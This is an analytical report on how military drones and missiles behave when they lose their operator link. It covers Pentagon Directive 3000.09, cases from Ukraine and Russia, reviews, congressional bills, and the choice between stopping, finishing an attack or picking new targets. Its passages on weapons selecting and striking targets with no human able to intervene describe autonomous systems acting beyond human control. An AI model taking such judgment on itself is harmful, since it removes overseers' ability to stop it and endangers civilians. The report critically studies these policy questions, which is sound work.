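An image lock requires the target to be in the picture when the operator selects it. A weapon that flies for a long time towards a group of vehicles seen earlier, for instance by a reconnaissance aircraft, has to find the group itself. Its software can calculate how large an area to search from the group's last known position, the time of the sighting and a description of the vehicles.

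Tanks that drive off at 30 kilometers per hour can be anywhere within 10 kilometers of their last known position after 20 minutes, a circle of about 314 square kilometers. After 40 minutes, the circle is four times as large. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but any tank of the right model within the circle matches the target description. For the first few minutes, the weapon is probably looking for the group the operator selected, but after an hour it is closer to attacking a type of target.

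The directive distinguishes a discrete group of targets from a type of target, and the same behavior can fall into either category. A short flight, a slow target or a narrow field of view keeps the software on the group the operator intended.

In June 2025, Ukraine's Operation Spiderweb used quadcopters to attack aircraft at airfields deep inside Russia. Just Security reports that operators chose the final target groups on their screens. The drones could adjust their flight after losing the signal, identify and rank targets by computer vision, and detonate on impact. Conditions were favorable because parked aircraft on a known airfield form a discrete group and don't scatter in the minutes before a drone arrives. The Pentagon would probably have classed the drones as semi-autonomous, though the software decided which aircraft in the group to hit first.

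### Searching an area for a type of target

At the far end of the scale, a person chooses an area and a type of target, and the weapon finds the individual targets. Losing the link makes little difference because nobody approves each attack. Both texts class this as an autonomous weapon.

Weapons have long been able to find targets that emit signals, such as the radars that Israel's Harpy has hunted since the early 1990s. A simple receiver can recognize a radar's signal, but recognizing a vehicle from a picture is much harder. Horowitz thinks it is easier to show that algorithms can accurately attack ships or aircraft than to show that they can accurately attack people, especially if the software would also have to judge whether a person was a combatant. He gives the example of an imagined second generation of Collaborative Combat Aircraft, which commanders would authorize to attack enemy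 bombers without asking a pilot before each shot.

Some of the kits in Ukraine already have the basic ability. With open-source autopilot software, ZIR can load a mission to find and attack targets inside a set zone without any communications. It can identify objects including tanks, artillery, infantry, minivans and civilian cars. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a Swedish drone had chosen its own target and bombed it, relying on a map that a person had drawn. If the map marked where the drone could attack, it would help to meet the 2023 requirement to limit an attack to an area. It would not make the weapon semi-autonomous, because a person who draws a boundary hasn't selected a target inside it.

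Russia's V2U may be the first weapon of this kind in regular combat use against vehicles and people. Ukrainian analysts who examined intercepted V2Us found a computer able to run recognition software but none of the communication parts an operator would need to control the drone. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* concluded in April 2026, based on this and the drone's behavior in battle, that Russia had probably fielded a fully autonomous weapon, and was still developing it despite civilian casualties. A weapon without an operator's link has no lost-link behavior and does the same thing with or without jamming.

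A few months later, *Defining Autonomy* was less definite. It stated that nobody had yet fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia had come closest, but elsewhere it described Russia as already fielding fully autonomous systems. CSIS's standard is higher than the directive's, which may be part of the explanation. It requires a machine to take a goal, plan its own route, find its target and choose how to strike. The V2U could meet the directive's definition without meeting that standard.

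An attack made without a data link is weak evidence that the weapon was autonomous. A 2021 United Nations report described the Turkish Kargu-2 drone engaging convoys and retreating fighters in Libya without a data connection to its operator. Some analysts concluded that the drone was fully autonomous, but its maker, STM, disputed this and says a human operator carries out its strikes. The missing connection is compatible with both accounts, because a drone following an image lock doesn't need one either. To tell which account is correct, an investigator would have to know whether a person had chosen the target before the link was lost.

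### What a weapon can do and what its users allow

Anduril's Altius 600 and 700 drones run on the company's Lattice software platform and can hunt in coordinated groups. They can do more than their users allow. Anduril has marketed them as having an "operator on the loop", a person who supervises and can step in. Just Security traces the report that an operator still makes the final decision to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive.

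The two descriptions lead to opposite results when a jammer cuts the link. If the Altius needs its operator's approval, it can't attack anything the operator hasn't approved. If the operator only supervises, the drone can continue its attack, but the operator can no longer stop it. An outsider can't tell from the drone what it will do, because the hardware is the same in both cases and its behavior depends on a software setting and the unit's orders.

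In 2026, Ukrainian Defense Minister Mykhailo Fedorov announced that a Ukrainian interceptor drone had shot down a Russian Shahed attack drone with 95 percent of the process automated, from launch to destruction. Euromaidan Press' *One click from operator* describes the rest as a single click by the operator. If the link fails before that click, the interceptor can't complete the attack unless its software can proceed without it.

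CSIS found that people in Ukraine generally still decide whether to attack, and that pilots confirm the target before terminal guidance takes over. This was a matter of practice, since Ukraine had no legal definition of an autonomous weapon. Makarchuk said that Brave1 was already planning for a near future with no connection between pilot and drone at the front. Without that connection, a person could choose a target only before launch, if at all.

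### Tan's case for updating the definitions

In July 2026 Noah Tan wrote in Just Security that the directive's definitions need an update, though not a rewrite. He argues partly that people use the same words for different things. Some terms describe what a weapon can do, others describe military policy, and contractors will use whatever terms win contracts. AeroVironment's use of both "automatic" and "aided" for one function is an example of this ambiguity, whatever the reason for it.

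Tan first asks the Pentagon to show how its definitions apply to existing weapons, especially those that attack groups. The 2023 text gives examples of a specific target group but doesn't define how tightly bound the group must be. His example of a tank formation that scatters before the drones arrive is hard to resolve under the present wording, and the calculated growth of the search area supports his concern. A rule could limit the time since the last sighting, the size of the search area, or both. Without such a rule, each program office must decide when a search for a group has become a search for a type of target.

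Tan's treatment of capability is less convincing. He reads the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon as covering one that is "able and authorized" to act by itself, but the directive uses only the word "can". His version is a sensible description of how militaries use the Altius, but if the Pentagon adopted it, an office could take a weapon out of the autonomous category by withholding permission, and an order could restore it on the day the jamming started. The 2023 rule about modes is meant to cover such cases.

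Tan also wants the update to cover AI that plans attacks rather than steering weapons. He cites the company Scale AI, which describes software agents that would gather information and propose courses of action to commanders. CSIS goes further in *Defining Autonomy*, proposing that any software able to select and engage targets without further human intervention should count as an autonomous weapon system, whether it runs inside a munition or directs munitions from elsewhere.

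The proposal would matter when a drone loses its link. If software at a headquarters picks a truck and sends a drone to attack it, the drone might lock onto the truck just before a jammer cuts the connection. The drone would then finish attacking a target that no person had selected, although from the outside this would look like an ordinary image lock. An official who examined only the drone could easily class it as semi-autonomous, because everything it does after the link fails is terminal guidance.

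## How has the Pentagon applied the directive, and where does it stand now?

The directive is public, but very little is public about how the Pentagon applies it. No weapon is publicly known to have passed or failed a senior review, or to have received a waiver. The text may soon change, because President Trump ordered the Pentagon in June 2026 to update it by early September. A search of news reports and the web on 6 December 2026 found no updated version.

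### Senior reviews and waivers

As of March 2019, no weapon had gone through the senior review, which the Congressional Research Service attributed to the United States not developing lethal autonomous weapons. Semi-autonomous weapons that broke the lost-communications clause also needed the review. Barring a waiver, then, any semi-autonomous weapon fielded on a drone by then either met the clause or was fielded because its program mistakenly believed it did.

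The count of zero could mean that the department built no autonomous weapons, or that it rarely classified its weapons as autonomous. The services decided for themselves whether a weapon needed the review, and the 2012 text gave them considerable discretion. The Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, for example, counted as semi-autonomous although it could search for its target without human contact.

After 2019 the department became less forthcoming. In August 2023 it announced Replicator, a program to field thousands of cheap autonomous vehicles quickly, mainly with China in mind. Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported that a Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon for deployment. Reviews may have begun by then, or the department may have stopped discussing individual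 programs.

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, updated in March 2026, is worded more loosely than it was in 2019. It describes lethal autonomous weapons as "not yet in widespread development" and adds that U.S. policy does not prohibit them. It also explains that militaries want them in order to keep operating where an enemy has degraded or cut off communications. The weapons that most need the senior review are therefore largely those meant to operate without a communications link.

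Congress has meanwhile required the Pentagon to tell it more. Its yearly defense policy law, the National Defense Authorization Act, has added a reporting duty three times:

| Law | What the Pentagon must report to Congress | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fiscal year 2024, Section 251 | Any change to the directive, with the reasons | Within 30 days |
| Fiscal year 2025, Section 1066 | The approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons | Every year through 2029 |
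| Fiscal year 2026, Section 1061 | Each waiver under the directive, with the reasons, the weapon and the expected duration | Within 30 days |

The first two come from the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The third comes from *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The 2026 law also adds legal reviews to what the yearly report must cover.

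These duties are useful but limited. The Pentagon must give the information to congressional committees, whose members may know of reviews that the public does not. A waiver notice can arrive up to a month after the deputy secretary has granted the waiver, so lawmakers can object to the waiver but not prevent it. More important for lost links, the yearly report and the waiver notices cover only weapons that the Pentagon regards as autonomous. If a drone has a dormant ability to hunt for targets but its service has recorded it as semi-autonomous, neither law would clearly bring it to the committees' attention.

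Even a published list of approved weapons would not show whether commanders could use a weapon after it lost its communications link. That would depend on the conditions attached to the approval, and officials might have assumed either a working link or heavy jamming from the start. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether the reviewing officials have ever set a condition on use after a lost link, or whether they have rejected a weapon. The documents in which programs explain why their weapons need no review are also internal.

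*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) covers an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. According to the article, officials said that weapons and other projects with AI did not always closely follow the Pentagon's guidelines. The projects the auditors surveyed included some for recognizing targets and for seeing through camouflage.

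The audit's finding concerns the AI guidelines, not the senior review. But the Department of Defense connected the two in 2023 by adding its ethical principles for AI to the directive. Under one of those principles, people should be able to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that behaves in unintended ways. Nobody can do that remotely once the link is lost, so a program that follows the principle needs an automatic substitute, such as a timer. The audit is a reason not to assume that every program has one.

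### What the directive demands, according to Horowitz

Michael Horowitz, who ran the 2023 revision, wrote in War on the Rocks in May 2025 that the directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human in the loop, meaning a person who approves each attack, though some autonomous weapons need the senior review.

Horowitz calls the conditions for approval "commonsense requirements that any weapon system should be able to meet", such as demonstrating that people can use the weapon in a way that complies with U.S. law. He says some weapons skip the review because the ordinary review processes are good enough for non-lethal systems and for autonomous defenses of bases and ships, which militaries have had for decades.

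This account of the text is accurate, and it makes the directive look like less of an obstacle than many officials believe. It also shows that the approval conditions add little for a weapon that loses its link. If any decent weapon should meet them, the review mainly requires senior leaders to examine the case and sign. They may well ask what happens under jamming, since the test plan has to address enemy countermeasures, but the conditions don't specify which answer is acceptable.

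His reason for the exemptions is weaker for the supervised weapons on uncrewed vehicles and vessels that the 2023 text added, because the decades of experience come mostly from defenses with a crew beside them, while these weapons have a supervisor who depends on a communications link.

Thirteen months later the department described its policy differently. An unnamed official told NOTUS, for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that the directive maintains that a human operator "has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. Neither version of the directive contains such a rule. The statement might be true as a description of practice if the United States has not used weapons that choose their own targets, or if the official counted the decision to launch as being in the loop. In the second case, the phrase would cover both a missile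 that hunts for targets out of radio contact and a drone whose pilot approves each attack.

A program manager who believes the official rather than Horowitz will probably design a weapon to hold its fire when the link drops, even though a weapon is allowed to do otherwise if the right people approve it.

### The dispute with Anthropic

A dispute over who may set limits on autonomous weapons became public in February 2026. On 9 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered a new policy requiring companies that sell AI models to the department to accept "any lawful use" of them, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, rejected contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance.

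On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The Congressional Research Service reports that Hegseth then directed the department to designate the company a supply-chain risk to national security and to bar defense contractors from working with it.

Anthropic's limit was stricter than the directive, which permits autonomous weapons after a senior review. The argument for the government's position is that elected leaders and the chain of command should decide how the military fights, and that a supplier who can withhold a function may do so during a war. The argument for a limit in the contract is that "lawful" covers a lot. The directive is a policy that the department can rewrite or waive, so a weapon could go beyond it without breaking any law, but the department cannot change a contract by itself.

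### The June memorandum

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, gave the defense secretary 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. It also requires a review of the directive every year. The department had previously worked to a ten-year limit, and Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the timing of that year's revision came from "the timelines of DoD bureaucracy", Breaking Defense reported.

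The memorandum says the update should keep up with AI, respect the chain of command and fit the administration's wider policy on AI in national security. That policy is to speed up adoption and remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" while ensuring that AI systems are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. The memorandum has no instructions on lost communications, jamming or the senior review.

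Two of those qualities, controllability and robustness, conflict when a link drops. The memorandum defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". Nobody can do either for a weapon that is out of contact, so controllability favors a weapon that stops. The memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions, which favors a weapon that continues through jamming. Whoever drafts the update has to choose between them or find a rule that partly satisfies both, such as letting a weapon finish an attack its operator had begun.

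Another sentence could support letting drones continue after they lose their link. It directs agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system on which American troops depend. It seems to be aimed mainly at suppliers, since it came a few months after the quarrel with Anthropic and contract clauses are the first remedy named. Read literally, though, it also covers jamming. If a drone always gives up when its link fails, an enemy can disable it by jamming the link, so an officer who wanted drones to keep attacking could cite the sentence.

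The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on "sensitive national security issues", due within the same 90 days. Part of the policy on AI in weapons could therefore be secret even when the directive is public.

One week after the signing, Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, sent Hegseth six questions about the update. Gallego (2026) asked how it would prevent friendly fire, what would protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and whether those countries' governments knew about autonomous weapons on their territory. He worried that an adversary might provoke an accident with a hastily fielded weapon so that the host country would close its bases or airspace to the United States. None of the questions mentions lost links. In the closest one, he asked how the department would keep foreign adversaries from manipulating weapons into friendly fire or civilian harm, and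 jamming is an obvious way to attempt that. Gallego requested answers by 26 June. He had not received a reply when NOTUS interviewed him the week after he sent the letter.

Horowitz, who was calmer, told NOTUS that he had helped draft the 2023 text so that it would adapt to new technology, and that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons. He added that Congress could make a difference by passing a law that put humans at the center of decisions to use force. Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, doubted that any AI policy could stay current for more than about six months, which is an argument for the yearly review.

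### Has the update appeared?

In late July Just Security still described the update as pending. The search on 6 December, 94 days after the deadline, found no new text, no announcement of one and no report on what it would contain. The latest version found was from January 2023. The department may still have issued an update, because it can post a directive on a Pentagon website without a press release, and it could restrict the directive's circulation.

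If Hegseth issued the update on time, he had to notify the defense committees by about 3 October and explain his reasons. That notice need not be public either. If he missed the deadline, there are few legal consequences. The memorandum includes the usual clause that it gives nobody a right to enforce it in court, so the pressure to finish would have to come from the president or Congress.

Until a new text turns up, the provisions that bear on lost links are those of 2023.

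### What Congress was considering

Congress could also write some of these rules into law, so that the department could not change them by itself. On 8 June 2026, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, senior Democrats on the Senate's defense spending and armed services committees, proposed requirements for reviewing and verifying autonomous weapons in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026). Two days later the Armed Services Committee, which has a Republican majority, approved a defense policy bill for fiscal year 2027 that largely follows their text.

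According to Liang, the Senate bill would write the senior review into law. Autonomous weapons would have to allow supervision by human operators, have some method of intervention or termination, and include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control. They would also have to record how they selected their targets.

These requirements bear on lost links more directly than anything in the June memorandum, but they don't settle the matter. An operator can't manually control a drone that a jammer has cut off, so a strict reader could conclude that a weapon built to hunt without a link would be illegal. A more lenient reader could point to the word "termination", since a timer or a boundary on the map can end an attack without an operator. The same bill urges the department to "maximize uses" of autonomy, which suggests that it isn't meant to rule out weapons for heavily jammed areas.

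The bill would also set up a repository for system failures, unintended behavior and near misses. The Air Force's accident reports on Predators and Reapers leave out near misses. The repository could show how often autonomous weapons misbehave after losing a link but don't hit anything. The Pentagon's testing office would have to check that weapons work against enemies who adapt, but the administration's budget request for the year would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

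The House committee's version, approved on 5 June, is much looser. It would require the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same issues, but would leave the details to the department. Liang thought it was uncertain whether the Senate's rules would reach final passage.

### Who would decide

The Pentagon has also been changing who buys and runs its drones. Williams (2026) reported in *Under new management* that in early July Hegseth ordered the creation of a single "direct reporting portfolio manager" for unmanned offensive and defensive systems. Directive 3000.09 requires each program to record why its weapon needs no senior review, so for programs that move under the new manager, that judgment may now start in one office instead of several. This could make the classifications more consistent, but if the office reads "intended to function" leniently, it would do so for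 every drone in its portfolio.

A larger change followed on 30 September, when Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command. According to *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026), the command will have "service-like authorities", the kind of power to develop and buy equipment that the Army, Navy or Air Force normally holds. Hegseth wanted operators, engineers and entrepreneurs to work together to adapt quickly, and he wanted decisions and money moved closer to frontline units. He drew the lesson from Ukraine, where developers constantly change drone software to keep up with jammers and decoys.

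Cycles this fast are hard to combine with a review in Washington. A software update that changes what a drone does after losing its link can reach a unit in days, but the 2023 text requires senior approval for some of those updates first. Somebody close to the front would have to recognize which ones need it and be willing to wait.

The division of labor would also change. At present a service develops a weapon and judges whether it needs the review, and a combatant commander, usually in a different chain of command, must use it as its approval allows. With the powers of a service, the new command could write the requirement for what a drone does without a link, buy the drone, judge whether it counts as autonomous and train the units that fly it. The reviewing officials, including Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, would still stand above the command, but they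 would see only the weapons it sent them.

The command does not exist yet. A team called Project Agincourt is preparing it under Owen West, who took leave from running the department's Defense Innovation Unit, and Max Strasiser, a senior chief in the Navy SEALs. Vincent (2026) obtained their 30 November memorandum, which sets deadlines of 7 January 2027 for nominating a commander and 1 October 2027 for a first working version of the command (*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

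The memorandum describes the mission as building cheap unmanned systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying targets that cost more than the weapons used against them. Neither the memorandum nor Hegseth's speech, as Vincent reported them, gives the command a role in the directive's reviews. Such a role may come up in the talks with Congress about the command's powers, which the team planned to hold by 31 December. A new unified command needs a law, but according to the memorandum, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" if Congress does not pass one.

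## Should a weapon that loses its link stop, finish its attack or choose a new target?

Neither the June memorandum nor the bills in Congress settle what a weapon should do once its crew can no longer reach it. In The Cipher Brief's interview *A Revolution in Artificial Intelligence*, Scharre laid out the options for a combat drone that loses contact. It could come home, stay and take pictures, strike fixed targets planned beforehand, attack a new threat without authorization, or shoot back when fired on.

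*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) names these options. A fail-safe weapon attacks only targets people authorized beforehand, and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. A fail-dangerous weapon may also use limited lethal force against whoever attacks it. A fail-deadly weapon may attack new targets that nobody has approved. The fail-safe category covers both a weapon that stops at once and one that finishes an attack already ordered, although the arguments for those two are quite different.

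### The case for stopping

On 17 April 1999, during the air campaign over Kosovo, two American F-15E jets targeted a mobile radar in Serbia. They used a weapon that an officer steers from the cockpit by watching its infrared picture. Twelve seconds before impact, the picture sharpened and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed the outline of a church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar.

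Scharre uses the episode to separate three jobs the crew did at the same time: aiming the weapon, judging whether the strike was worth the harm, and catching a mistake. Software can take over the aiming, but if the link had failed fifteen seconds before impact, nobody could have done the other two.

He measures this risk by "damage potential", the harm a malfunctioning weapon can do before somebody corrects it. It grows with the weapon's explosive load, speed and reach, and with the time until a person can step in. If the weapon is out of contact, nobody may be able to step in until it runs out of ammunition or fuel. A weapon that stops when the link drops can do little harm afterwards, except where it comes down.

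Responsibility is also easier to trace if a weapon attacks only while connected, because a person approved each strike knowing what the sensors showed at that moment. In *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, a paper for the National Defense University, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that choosing and engaging targets should require immediate human evaluation and approval. They accept that this takes time, and think the delay allows better judgment about civilian harm. Their argument addresses slow approval, but a jammer can block approval entirely, and under their rule the weapon then could not attack.

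### What the enemy gains when a weapon stops

Jamming alone can defeat a weapon that always stops when it loses its link. T. X. Hammes, a researcher at the National Defense University, argues in the Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* that the contest between drones and jammers leads logically to full autonomy, since a drone that needs no radio link has none to jam. He also considers it unethical to send citizens to war without the weapons to win it, because more of them will die.

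Hammes makes an exception that supporters of stopping can cite. When American drones hunted individuals, analysts had days or weeks to study each target, and senior officers usually consulted lawyers before deciding. He thinks refusing autonomous weapons was right in those conditions and still would be.

A weapon that stops its attack also has to go somewhere, and an enemy may learn where. A drone that flies home by a stored route, or circles a fixed point as the Army's Shadow does, becomes an easy target for anyone who has watched a few lost links. The enemy could even jam the link to send the drone there. Scharre calls exploiting predictable behavior this way "behavioral hacking." Planners can change routes and holding points between flights, but the airfield crew and friendly air defenses need to know them, and a drone in an unexpected place may draw friendly fire.

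### Finishing the attack

In *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), Robert Work, deputy secretary of defense from 2014 to 2017, proposes that once a person begins a sequence meant to end in lethal force, the weapon may complete it without further oversight, within set legal, geographic and time limits. His example is the CBU-105, a guided dispenser that releases 40 small munitions over a group of armored vehicles. Each munition finds its own vehicle within seconds, so supervising every attack would take 40 operators. He warns that requiring such supervision could push commanders back to unguided weapons, which would harm bystanders more.

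The comparison is fair for the last seconds of a flight but less convincing for a drone that flies for an hour. By the time it arrives, the selected truck may have unloaded its ammunition, its crew may have surrendered, or families may have gathered around it. The target can also be wrong at launch. In the Kosovo strike, the crew had launched at coordinates from an operations center, so the choice was probably wrong from the start, and a weapon that finished the attack would have hit the church.

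An expiry time on the operator's choice of target would remove much of the first problem. The choice might expire after a few minutes for a moving truck but could remain valid for days for a bridge. The directive's requirement to stop or obtain further input lends some support to an expiry time but doesn't specify how long it should be.

### Choosing a new target

Targets move, often because their crews expect an attack. After the 1991 Gulf War, the United States developed the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System (LOCAAS) to find missile launchers that fired and then drove off. It could fly up to 70 miles, search 62 square miles and attack anything that matched its library of approved targets.

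The weapon passed its tests, but according to Work the Pentagon never fielded it, because leaders worried that the risk of hitting the wrong thing grew as the weapon searched longer and over a wider area. A data link would have let a person check the target, but it would have cost more and given the enemy something to attack.

Misidentification is the main reason for this caution. Scharre cites an experiment in which image-recognition software identified animals and other objects, with more than 99.6 percent confidence, in pictures that looked to people like static or wavy lines. The software dates from 2015, and recognition has improved a great deal since. But Scharre's worry was that the software made mistakes no person would make, which an operator can't easily plan around.

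Work replies that people misidentify targets too. One analysis attributed about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification, mostly by human operators. This is a good argument for giving operators better software but a weaker one for doing without them, because a connected weapon can have both an operator and better software. The American C-RAM system, which shoots down rockets and mortar rounds aimed at bases, automatically blocks fire around friendly aircraft, and a person still confirms each target.

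Where a weapon operates matters as much as its software. Horowitz suggests, as a rule of thumb, that autonomous weapons are easier to justify on a "cleaner" battlefield, and he counts an autonomous tank among the hardest cases. The CAPTOR, a Cold War sea mine that released a torpedo at submarines, was one of the easier cases because it ignored surface ships, no civilians were underwater, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

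Scharre doubts that attackers need to let weapons choose new targets, because a person in a nearby aircraft or vehicle could often keep a short-range link that resists jamming. He sees more value in letting a disconnected drone defend itself with limited force. But an enemy could exploit this permission by jamming the drone and then firing at it from beside a crowd or a neutral country's border post.

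### One hundred invented sorties

An example with invented numbers illustrates the tradeoff. Suppose an army flies 100 sorties against vehicles, and 60 lose the link. The 40 that keep it make 20 hits. If the other 60 stop, they add none. If they finish the attacks their operators had ordered and 40 percent succeed, they add 24. If they choose new targets, they might hit 27 valid ones and 3 wrong ones, such as civilian trucks.

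Now suppose most targets have moved, so finishing the attack succeeds only 10 percent of the time and adds 6 hits. The result of choosing new targets stays the same, assuming the vehicles are still somewhere in the search area.

| Behavior after a lost link (all figures invented) | Valid hits from 100 sorties, most targets still there | Valid hits from 100 sorties, most targets gone | Wrong targets hit |
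|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Finish the attack | 44 | 26 | 0 |
| Choose a new target | 47 | 47 | 3 |

The connected drones hit half the time. If disconnected drones also hit half of the selected targets that are still there, a 40 percent success rate means that 80 percent of the targets stayed put, and a 10 percent rate means that 20 percent did. In the first case, choosing a new target instead of finishing the attack adds 3 valid hits and 3 wrong ones. In the second, it adds 21 valid hits and the same 3 wrong ones.

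More generally, let *s* be the share of selected targets still in place. Finishing the attack adds 30 × *s* hits, which is more than the 27 from choosing new targets only if *s* is above 0.9. This ignores wrong hits. If a commander thinks one wrong hit cancels out *w* valid ones, choosing new targets is better only while *w* is below 9 − 10*s*. That limit is 1 when 80 percent of the targets are still in place and 7 when 20 percent are. A commander who would not accept destroying a bus full of civilians in exchange for seven trucks would choose to finish the attack in both cases.

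The example favors finishing, because it leaves out the wrong hits that decoys and mistaken choices would cause there too. It also undervalues stopping by treating a drone that comes home as wasted. If all 60 landed safely and flew once more under the same jamming, 24 would keep their links and score 12 hits. Stopping would then yield 32 hits, compared with 26 from finishing when most targets have gone, assuming that finishing uses up the drone.

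The number of lost links could also change, because an enemy who learned that the drones stop would have good reason to jam more. If all 100 drones lost their links, stopping would produce no hits. Finishing the attack would produce 40 valid hits, or 10 if the targets had moved, and choosing new targets would produce 45 valid hits and 5 wrong ones. An enemy could adapt to these two rules as well, by moving vehicles more often if the drones finished their attacks, and by using decoys or parking among civilian trucks if they chose new targets.

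### Errors that repeat and errors that escalate

Three wrong hits in 30 attacks might be separate accidents, but drones of one model run the same software, so a flaw in one is probably in all of them. Suppose a flaw has a one-in-ten chance of appearing in a given campaign and, when it does, makes all 30 attacks hit the wrong targets. The average is still three wrong hits per campaign, but nine campaigns in ten would have none and the tenth would have 30.

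Identical machines can fail at the same time. Scharre recounts that eight F-22 fighters suffered a total computer failure when they crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific. His worst case is mass fratricide, in which many autonomous weapons attack their own side at once. A person who approves each attack would probably notice after the first mistakes, and Scharre compares that person to the circuit breakers that halt trading on financial markets. Without a link, commanders can still stop launching more drones, but they may learn of the problem late. Testing is of limited help because, as Human Rights Watch pointed out in 2013, it is hard to recreate an enemy who adapts.

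These errors could do more damage before a war than during one. Suppose two navies are jamming each other's drones in a standoff, and nobody has fired. If a jammed drone is allowed to choose its own targets, a misread radar signal could start a battle that neither government wanted. A drone that can only finish attacks would be harmless here, because nobody has ordered an attack. Small Wars Journal (2026) warns that autonomous weapons in combat shorten the time for decisions and leave less room for deliberate de-escalation. A lost link leaves even less room, because a government could not reach its drones to call them off.

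### Judgment before launch or control until impact

People who disagree about these defaults often disagree about when a person must exercise judgment. In Work's view, an attack meets the standard of appropriate judgment if it belongs to a sequence tied to a deliberate human decision. The Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* makes a similar argument about choosing a weapon's program, meaning its permitted target classes, rules of engagement and level of autonomy. A person makes that choice at human speed and on the record, as the commander of an Aegis ship does when choosing a mode.

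In the Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework*, Deveraux (2026) urges the Pentagon to define appropriate judgment for the whole engagement, with rules on certification, authority, restriction and accountability. He thinks it fixates on what an operator can do after activating a weapon. By his standard, a lost link changes little as long as people exercised appropriate judgment beforehand.

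Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic want stricter limits than the directive sets. In Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023), they prefer the word "control" to the directive's "judgment" because it covers both the mental judgment and the physical act needed to prevent harm. A commander who approves a mission exercises judgment, but nobody can physically intervene once the link fails. They want to prohibit weapons that by their nature select and engage targets without meaningful human control, prohibit all autonomous weapons that target people, and regulate other autonomous weapons.

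Their position rules out letting a weapon without a link choose new human targets, and probably most other new targets. It leaves more room for finishing an attack, because a person has already selected the target, although their emphasis on the physical act counts against long flights out of contact.

The two groups are also concerned with what happens after a wrongful attack. Human Rights Watch's *Urgent Need for Treaty on Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) presents a joint report, which finds that weapons acting on sensor inputs instead of human inputs would violate the rights to life and to a remedy. Hammes sees no accountability gap, because a person has to activate every weapon and investigators can still ask who fired it and who gave the order.

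Work is right that there will be people to name, but it's less clear that they will have done anything punishable. Under his own principles, whoever authorizes an attack needs enough information about the weapon, the target and the civilians nearby. A commander can meet that condition for one truck on a road, but hardly anyone could for a six-hour search of a province, and the commander might truthfully say that nobody could have foreseen the bus.

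The case for judgment before launch also depends on the Pentagon continuing to require that judgment. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that a Pentagon memorandum on AI in January "apparently removed" the requirement, though the 2023 directive still contains it.

### Commander's intent as a list of limits

U.S. Army soldiers who lose contact with their commander can follow the commander's intent, which states the result an operation should achieve and the key tasks that lead to it, so that they can adapt when their orders no longer fit. *Commander's Intent for Machines* (2025), an article by Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Corbett for the Modern War Institute at West Point, proposes a version for drones.

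In Corbett's scenario, a ground unit launches small drones to find enemy equipment on a list ranked by importance, and jamming soon cuts the drones off. Each drone then flies to a series of areas that the unit marked before launch and scans its video for objects on the list. When it finds one, it calculates the object's map position, using inertial sensors and a map it builds of its surroundings if GPS has failed too. It then flies back to where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until it can report, and people decide whether the artillery fires. Corbett wrote that the necessary technology existed but that no single military drone combined it.

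A commander could use the same method for an attack. For example, the commander might order the drone above the two trucks to attack the selected truck only until 14:20 and only on a certain five-kilometer stretch of road, and to break off if anyone on foot comes within 100 meters. Adding "or any other truck of this model" would let the drone choose a new target, and under the 2023 text the drone would then need a senior review.

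Limits like these keep an old targeting decision from lasting indefinitely and restrict how much damage a faulty weapon can do, but they don't make its software better at recognizing trucks. A drone that mistakes a bus for the truck will attack it if the bus is on the specified road at the specified time, and the rule about people on foot works only if the camera detects them.

The drone also receives only part of the commander's intent. Corbett concentrates on key tasks because they are the easiest part to turn into machine instructions, so the drone doesn't have the reasons behind them. A lieutenant who knows why the commander wants a truck destroyed can hold fire on finding that it carries prisoners. Corbett's return flight towards the operator is also risky because an enemy who follows the drone may find the unit that launched it.

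### Getting a permission back

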